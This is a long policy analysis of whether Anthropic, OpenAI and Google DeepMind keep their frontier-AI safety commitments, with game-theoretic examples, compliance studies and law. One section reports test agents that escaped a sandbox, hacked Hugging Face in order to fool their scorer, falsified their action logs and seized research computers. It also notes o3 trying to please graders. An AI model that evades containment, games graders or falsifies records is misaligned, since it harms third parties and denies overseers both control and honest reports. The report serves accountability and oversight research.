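Some of these changes are hard to classify as stricter or looser. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for new weapons if it could significantly help a capable team cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, the model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which requires more skill, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

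Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December 2026. Under this version, the company must publish a risk report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger from its models and gives its reasons for proceeding. If its case for proceeding relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic may therefore find the industry's risk high and continue anyway, as long as it explains why.

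### The company's reasons

Anthropic gives three main reasons for the rewrite. It had hoped that other companies and governments would act once a model crossed a threshold, but the results were too ambiguous to convince anyone. One company might be unable to achieve the highest levels of safeguards without help. And if careful developers paused while others continued, the careless ones "would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

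Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It says it chose not to because this would have undermined the policy's intent. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) concedes that the situation the company fears, a careful developer pausing while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping and breaking it. This matches the last row of the example, where rewriting a promise early leaves a developer better off than breaking it later.

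Williams and Freund also report that Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. Suppose the tests are inconclusive. If the developer declares the threshold crossed, it must stop and loses 10. If it calls the results unclear and continues, there may be a 30% chance that outsiders later prove it wrong and it loses 12, which makes the expected loss 3.6. A penalty of 12 is enough to make the developer keep its promise to stop once it admits that the threshold has been crossed, but the penalty would have to exceed 33 to make it admit this.

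Version 2.2 required Anthropic to write a detailed case about misalignment once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It acknowledged that the decision was becoming harder and relied on judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for such models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. An outsider could not have told whether Anthropic honestly doubted that the model had crossed the threshold or was reluctant to say so, though these events do not prove that it avoided an inconvenient answer.

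*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had sped up its research "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version said the speed-up had plausibly exceeded that factor. METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so the public could not properly check the estimate.

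*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic then said it had met its own threshold. This somewhat supports the argument about incentives, since the company declared a high threshold crossed after it had removed the automatic pause. However, METR's inquiry may have mattered as much as the policy change. The declaration also had limited consequences. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development, closer checks of its models, and an outside review of its risk report. It must delay its work only in certain situations that depend on its rivals.

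### Had Anthropic promised more than it meant?

Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding. In an October 2023 essay, *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*, Hubinger, then a researcher at the company, argued that such policies were a better route to a pause than a call to stop at once. A reader of that essay, or of the policy's opening description, could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards fell behind, although a footnote contained the exception.

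Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", mainly because they thought it made the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that sacrifices a lot to stop gives others strong evidence that it takes the danger seriously. They doubted that a published report admitting unacceptable risk would have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

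They became more positive after considering three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but then it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, but this would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They had already considered a real pause unlikely, and they preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow.

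Their list doesn't include strengthening the promise, for example by giving someone outside the company the power to decide when the exception applied. They do suggest smaller steps in this direction, such as minimum spending on safety goals and board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain ability. They also point out that a company that blames a collective action problem for its weaker promise should press harder for regulation.

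Their verdict is convincing as a comparison between an honest policy and an unreliable one. But the rewrite also showed outsiders who had relied on the pause that the earlier assurance was weaker than it looked. Anyone could have seen this from the exception in 2024. A careful reader would have treated even the version without the exception as a statement of current intentions, because the company could change the policy on its own.

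Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily. In November 2026 it postponed pre-training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, to better protect the models' weights and improve their alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

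Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is evidence that Anthropic is willing to give something up for safety before training starts. But nobody outside the company could have counted on it in October, and Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough to resume.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

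OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and both revised them in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two main thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. This is closer to a real commitment to pause than anything in Anthropic's current policy.

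OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. This last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it doesn't set a minimum. If a rival's safeguards stop 20% of attacks, OpenAI could meet the condition with safeguards that stop 30%.

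Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves the company more discretion. Under the first version, from May 2024, if a model came close to a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold, *or* add other measures, such as more precise tests. The February 2025 version describes some safeguards as recommendations to the industry and says that the company's own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. A September 2025 revision extended the framework's safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of advanced models.

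| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to stop | Delays in stated situations that depend on rivals | Halt at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards | No unconditional promise |
| Role of competitors | They determine when it must delay or match others' safeguards | They may justify weaker requirements, under four conditions | Its adoption of safeguards may depend on theirs |
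| Who may change the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The company | The company |

All three companies thus leave room to change what they do if a rival is careless. One developer that ignores its safeguards could release the others from theirs, so an outsider who treats the companies' promises as independent may overestimate how much assurance they give together.

OpenAI made a more unusual promise in its charter of April 2018. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This would reverse the usual reasoning of "better us than them". A typical trigger would be the other project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

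Under the charter, OpenAI judges whether another project has the right values, takes enough care and is close enough to success, and the details are left to case-by-case agreements. Keeping the promise would also require a large sacrifice. If a developer loses 10 by stopping, it may lose more by handing its staff and computers to the winner, and with several strong competitors it would have to choose which one to help. OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic and Google in December 2026. It could say that neither rival meets the conditions, and nobody outside the company has the authority to rule that one does.

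### What could make a promise bind?

A law can raise the penalty for breaking a promise. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Such a fine is tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading system and would seldom exceed what a developer would lose by stopping, though a public case could further damage its reputation. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

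The European Union goes further. Developers that sign its 2025 Code of Practice agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. A fine of that size could change the calculation in the example. But the developer still proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so regulators would have to be ready to dispute its judgement.

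A contract could give a customer, an investor or a government the right to sue a developer that failed to stop. But the other party must want to enforce it, and an investor who would profit from the new model may prefer to release the developer. If rival developers signed a contract with each other, each would lose less ground to the other by stopping, but the contract might break competition law, which usually forbids companies from agreeing to limit what they produce. None of the leading developers appears to have signed a public contract of this kind.

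A developer could also hand over a deposit that it would lose if it went ahead. In the example, a deposit of 7 on top of the reputational loss of 4 would mean the developer lost 11 by breaking its promise, just enough to make stopping worthwhile. Some American mining companies have to post bonds that pay for restoring the land if they fail to do it themselves. An inspector can see whether a company has refilled a pit, but may not be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the developer itself decides whether the threshold has been crossed, a larger deposit also gives it a stronger reason to say it hasn't. Leading AI developers do not appear to have tried this either.

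Several developers have tried giving power to people with less to gain. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, was designed to choose a majority of the board. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the trust can demand an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers need its approval. A report that relies heavily on marginal risk needs its approval too. But the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether to go ahead, and the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

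OpenAI's experience shows that legal power may not be enough. In November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. The board was not trying to stop a training run, so the case is an imperfect test, but a board that did try would face the same difficulty if staff and investors wanted to continue. In October 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a safety committee with the authority to halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. The committee has legal backing that the 2023 board's decision lacked, but it still depends on the company's staff for information.

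A promise that depends on rivals' promises reduces what a developer loses by stopping, rather than raising the penalty for breaking its word. Anthropic has adopted two such promises that can require a delay. If it has or will soon have a model above its research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it has promised to delay until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it would delay until its own safety matches theirs. A third promise, to adopt a rival's better safeguard if it costs about the same, does not require a delay.

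The race is usually somewhere between these two situations. When the leading companies are a few months apart, Anthropic has no clear lead, and a single careless competitor releases it from its promise to match the others. Even a clear lead may not last long enough. If rivals are six months behind and the missing safety work takes nine months, Anthropic may resume before the work is finished, because its obligation ends when it no longer believes its lead is significant. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

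Two developers can also make conditional promises that never take effect. If each says "I will stop if you stop", both keep their word if neither stops. They need a common trigger, such as a date or a test result, after which each stops unless it has evidence that the other has not. With the figures in the table, each would then lose 3 by stopping instead of 10, and even a reputational penalty of 4 would be enough to make each keep its promise. But a developer that suspected its rival of continuing in secret would again expect to lose 10. Since companies use their best models internally before releasing them, each would have to let the other, or someone they both trusted, inspect its internal work.

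## Have developers kept their safety promises?

To judge a developer's promise to stop, outsiders can look at whether it kept its earlier promises. An earlier promise is useful evidence only if it was specific enough for people to recognise a breach, the developer has had occasion to keep it, and outsiders can see what the developer did.

Many safety promises fail at least one of these conditions. "We will test our models carefully" is too vague to break. Anthropic's pause commitment was fairly specific, but the company dropped it before having to choose whether to keep it. And a company could spend years neglecting its promise to guard its model weights without anyone outside finding out.

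A kept promise is also stronger evidence of reliability if it was hard to keep. Suppose half of all developers are reliable and keep every promise, while the rest keep 90% of easy promises and 20% of hard ones. Keeping one easy promise would raise the chance that a developer is reliable from 50% to only 53%, while keeping one hard promise would raise it to 83%.

### The White House commitments of 2023

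In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included having people attack their models to find weaknesses, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting what their models could do. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in 2024, but nobody set up a system to monitor whether the companies kept the commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024 and gave a company a point only if its own documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers independently scored every answer. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

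The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

A zero means the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to reveal its defences to thieves. But at least one company gave public evidence on each of the three security questions, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

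The scores can also overstate how well companies have done. The average for labelling AI-made sound and images was 92%, largely because companies that make neither passed automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Every question carries the same weight, so supporting AI education counts as much as having a programme to detect disloyal insiders. OpenAI came first without showing that it gave its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority.

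Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the promises had changed what companies did. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and might have done much of what they promised anyway. Every company reported its models' abilities, which is also a way to advertise the models.

### Report cards since Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that set the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

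In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues found frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories and scored them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Nearly all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a level of AI ability at which the company would pause development.

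The criteria were stricter than the Seoul commitments, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company broke 65% of its promises. Twelve companies kept their promise to publish a framework, but most left out the limits that would show when they had to stop, which makes it harder to hold them to their word.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, publishes a broader AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

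Meta's D in the index can be consistent with its 67% in the White House study, because the index also grades companies on things they never promised to do. Its experts relied on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. A company could do well in all three assessments even if a safeguard it had described was switched off in part of its research.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

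In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. The company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years, one of the few safety promises to include a number and a deadline.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more computing power and had never given it close to a fifth.

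OpenAI disputes that it broke the pledge. Altman wrote in August 2024 that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the company. OpenAI also told US senators that it had never meant the pledge for one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and "safety" can include much more, such as filters for current products.

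The amount promised is also unclear. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and went on to use 1,000 over the four years. A fifth of what it had secured would be 20 units, or 2% of what it used, while a fifth of everything it used would be 200 units. Altman's version may therefore promise far more computing power, though it is less specific about what that power is for.

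The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the pledge as first written. Some of the evidence against OpenAI comes from anonymous sources. The company could respond by publishing how much computing power the work has received, but it does not appear to have done so. Until it does, outsiders have little reason to give it credit for the pledge.

### Safety reports that arrived late

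The White House commitments also included a public report on each significant new model, with the results of safety tests. In 2025, three leading developers released models without such a report.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | Google called the first release experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No separate report | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
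| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | A safety adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring its public commitments. xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final safety framework and published it in August.

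OpenAI's explanation depends on how one reads "current" in the White House text. The version OpenAI signed in July 2023 covered models more powerful than the "current industry frontier" and named GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. GPT-4.1 was probably covered if "current" refers to July 2023, but if it refers to each model's release date, OpenAI can exclude any model that is not among the best when released.

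These lapses did no known harm, and the tests may have been done on time even where the reports were late. But publishing test results on the day of release is much easier than delaying a model. A developer that fails to do so gives outsiders some reason to doubt that it would keep a harder promise.

### Promises that cost something

Anthropic faced a more demanding test in May 2025. Its policy required stricter safeguards once the company could no longer rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model was that dangerous. It released the model with the stricter safeguards, including its weapons filters and tighter protection of the weights.

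In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that an experimental version of the filters increased the computation needed to run a model by about 24% and made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often. Anthropic accepted drawbacks of this kind even though the tests were inconclusive.

Anthropic kept this promise less completely than it seemed at the time. It had narrowed the security standard that same month, and its filters were not running on contractors' chats until April 2026. Outsiders who praised the company in 2025 could not have known that the filters were missing from those chats.

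Developers have also delayed or limited the release of models without a formal promise. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages over nine months in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to produce misleading text. When it released the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Such decisions cost a company sales but can bring publicity.

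### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to break into practice software and retrieve a code as proof. The company wanted to know how dangerous its models were so that it could choose suitable safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. But many found a way to exchange messages, got online and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

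OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI had never released. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released.

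The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Some of the tasks were impossible, and within hours the agents had found a way to produce the codes without solving the tasks. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained a code. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not help them.

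METR's investigators also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, with limited success. Greenblatt adds that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, while others refused, including one that called it "clearly unethical".

The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents then turned back to OpenAI and had full control of a group of its research computers by 19 July. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

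OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared system. The security team repaired it and the tests resumed, but those in charge of the repair did not know about the message board. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

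OpenAI already had much of what it needed to prevent this. It had built monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had also left out protections that it uses in its public products. In a later experiment, using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions made the model over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during the test.

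A safety case based on control would have listed those monitors as a safeguard, and a reviewer might have accepted the case without asking whether the monitors covered every test. A promise to stop couldn't have helped either during the week or so when OpenAI didn't know about the attack.

Outsiders have limited knowledge. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates and questions for the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators spent six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of the missing monitors comes only from the company.

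Other developers have this problem too. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major companies. Anthropic's models hacked real websites in three incidents that the company noticed only later. OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot", and one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get".

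The company then slowed down. It paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release and moved staff to security and safety. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It described the cost and the delays to its research as significant. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* links to a report that OpenAI had also paused work on a different model, Astra, after the model passed a "critical threshold" in its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

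OpenAI's pause on Astra may be the best test so far of a developer's promise to stop. The company's policy requires it to halt at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote only that models of this class "may have cyber-critical capabilities", but it stopped anyway, while rivals were close behind. It also had other reasons to be careful, since the whole industry was watching it after the break-in. By November it had released Astra models to the public. Outsiders could see the pause, but OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

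### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under a state law against unfair business practices and the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew was weak (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

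The state also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by advertising strong safeguards while disregarding its own policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state further accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by handing over little beyond blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

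OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The gap between 80 and 27 could be partly because the two sides define losing control differently.

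California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and repay money or profits gained through them. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is negligible for a company seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But it could count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled, and reach a far larger sum.

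The court orders and the precedent could matter more than the money. OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were largely voluntary. If California wins on the deception claim, developers will risk legal penalties for false public statements about their safety practices. Some may then keep their promises more carefully, while others may make fewer of them.

### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, seven weeks before the lawsuit, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures.

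Each company agreed to take four steps. First, it will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not break into computer systems. Second, an internal team will check that these controls work (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*). Third, an independent outside auditor will assess the controls. Fourth, a committee of the company's board will review the findings of both the internal team and the outside auditor (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

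The first two steps address what went wrong at OpenAI, where the monitors existed but did not cover the tests. They also apply during training, whereas many earlier promises took effect only at release. But the four steps include no capability threshold or duty to stop.

Trump said that he would name someone to oversee the accord and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Amodei called it "a start", and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the limited-government Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation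 but finds that it leaves questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

After studying the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that future ones be precise, fit each company's role and allow the public to check them. The new accord does little of this. It calls for "robust" controls but gives a company or an auditor no way to recognise them. It sets the same four steps for OpenAI and for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. And if an auditor discovers that a company left its monitors off during a dangerous test, the auditor reports this to the company's own board, which can decide what to do.

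## Can outsiders check, so that less rests on trust?

The public would have to take less on trust if people outside the developer's control checked its work than if audits went to the developer's own board. But a participant in the 2010 discussion about supervising the Singularity Institute described a dilemma. Inspection before launch could catch errors, while news that a superhuman AI was nearly finished could attract spies and meddlers. The participant thought secrecy should be the default.

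Another participant wanted examiners to work alongside the project from the start, so they could approve the finished system sooner. The person who had asked about supervision agreed with the case for secrecy but doubted that secrecy was still possible, since the participants were all writing about the project in public.

The dilemma has weakened since then. The leading developers advertise their models, so spies already know where to look. The secrets still worth stealing are the model weights, the training methods and the gaps in the safeguards. A company can show these to a few inspectors without publishing them. Anthropic has hired thousands of people, so giving six outsiders similar access, as it did in October 2026, adds little to the number who could leak something.

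In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, rejects the fear of leaks as a general excuse and thinks it should count only when intelligence points to a specific threat. Developers can also ask outsiders in advance what to do in hypothetical situations, without revealing whether any of them is real.

Publicity can still do harm, because a rival that learns it is close behind may skimp on safety to catch up, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Inspectors may therefore need to keep a developer's progress confidential while reporting publicly on whether it follows its safety rules.

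### Claims that somebody else can test

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) argued that developers should make "verifiable claims", statements that other people can test against evidence. For example, an outsider can test the claim "Our monitors ran on every internal test in June" if the company keeps records that the outsider can examine, but can't test "We take safety seriously" in this way.

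The paper recommends institutional ways to produce such evidence, including outside audits and a shared record of accidents. It also recommends software methods, such as logs of how a company built a system, and hardware methods, such as exact measurements of the computing power a project uses. Brundage has since founded AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing. Its 2026 proposal for auditing the leading companies describes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

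### What an inspector can see before the system is finished

Computing power is the easiest thing to check before training begins, because a large run needs a large number of chips for a long time. An inspector can estimate the total from

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a company plans to use 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each can do 10^15 operations per second, and the company expects to achieve 40% of that. The run will use about 3 × 10^26 operations. It will pass a threshold in European law, 10^25, on the third day and the California threshold, 10^26, after about a month. Purchase records and electricity bills would make a run of this size hard to hide. But although an inspector can use the total to judge how big the run is, they can infer little from it about what the model will be able to do, and nothing about its aims.

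Tests of unfinished models can reveal both to some extent. Apollo Research and OpenAI found a growing tendency to please the grader in successive versions of o3, and such tests could have shown this to outsiders. But outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. METR had three weeks with an early version of o3 in 2025, too late to influence most of its training.

Evaluators who work inside the company can start earlier. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about them and talk directly to staff. They can also check whether a safeguard is running where the company says it is. An evaluator with the right access might have noticed that OpenAI's monitors did not cover the ExploitGym test, or that Anthropic's weapons filters were off for its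 contractors.

However, a small team can check only a sample. Suppose a company has 500 test environments and the monitors are off in five of them. An evaluator who checks 50 at random has about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five. Checking 250 raises the chance to 97%. Software could check all 500, but then the evaluator has to trust the company's list of environments.

Employees may know about an environment missing from the list, but they have to be free to mention it. Saunders describes how OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and threatened to take back shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised it. It kept these agreements secret from current employees. Saunders points out that OpenAI could have dismissed a dissenting member of its safety advisory group and then used such an agreement to stop them warning the government.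 OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public in 2024.

Auditors can examine a company's safety procedures before it has designed the system. They can find out who has the authority to stop a training run, whether anyone has ever used that authority, and how the company would learn of an accident. The answers are useful signs of a developer's willingness to stop. But a company can follow every procedure and still build something dangerous, which is why older industries adopted safety cases.

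### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all cover the most powerful models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to comply with the AI Act, and developers can choose whether to sign it.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
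| Before or during training | A published safety framework | A published safety framework | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations; under the code, tests at set points in development |
| Before release | A public report on the model | A public report on the model | Under the code, a confidential safety report to the Commission |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Under the code, report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
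| Express power to stop a training run | No | No | No |

California's law also covers unreleased models. Large developers must regularly send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law protects whistleblowers too, but mainly employees whose job involves assessing or managing such risks, so an engineer in another department may have less protection. Loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably not qualify on that ground.

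The Commission has the strongest powers of the three authorities. It can demand information, test a model directly or through experts it appoints, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. These powers are aimed at models on sale in Europe, so a company that trains a model in the United States and uses it only internally there is largely beyond the Commission's reach.

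Legislators have tried to go further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and a way to shut a model down completely before they began training it. It would also have let the attorney general ask a court to intervene. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that rule. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that across the states the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do became law.

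### Proposals before Congress

The main AI safety bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It grew out of a draft they released in June. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal* (2026), the draft required outside audits of the leading developers, protected whistleblowers and allowed civil penalties. It would also have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but not state laws on how people use AI.

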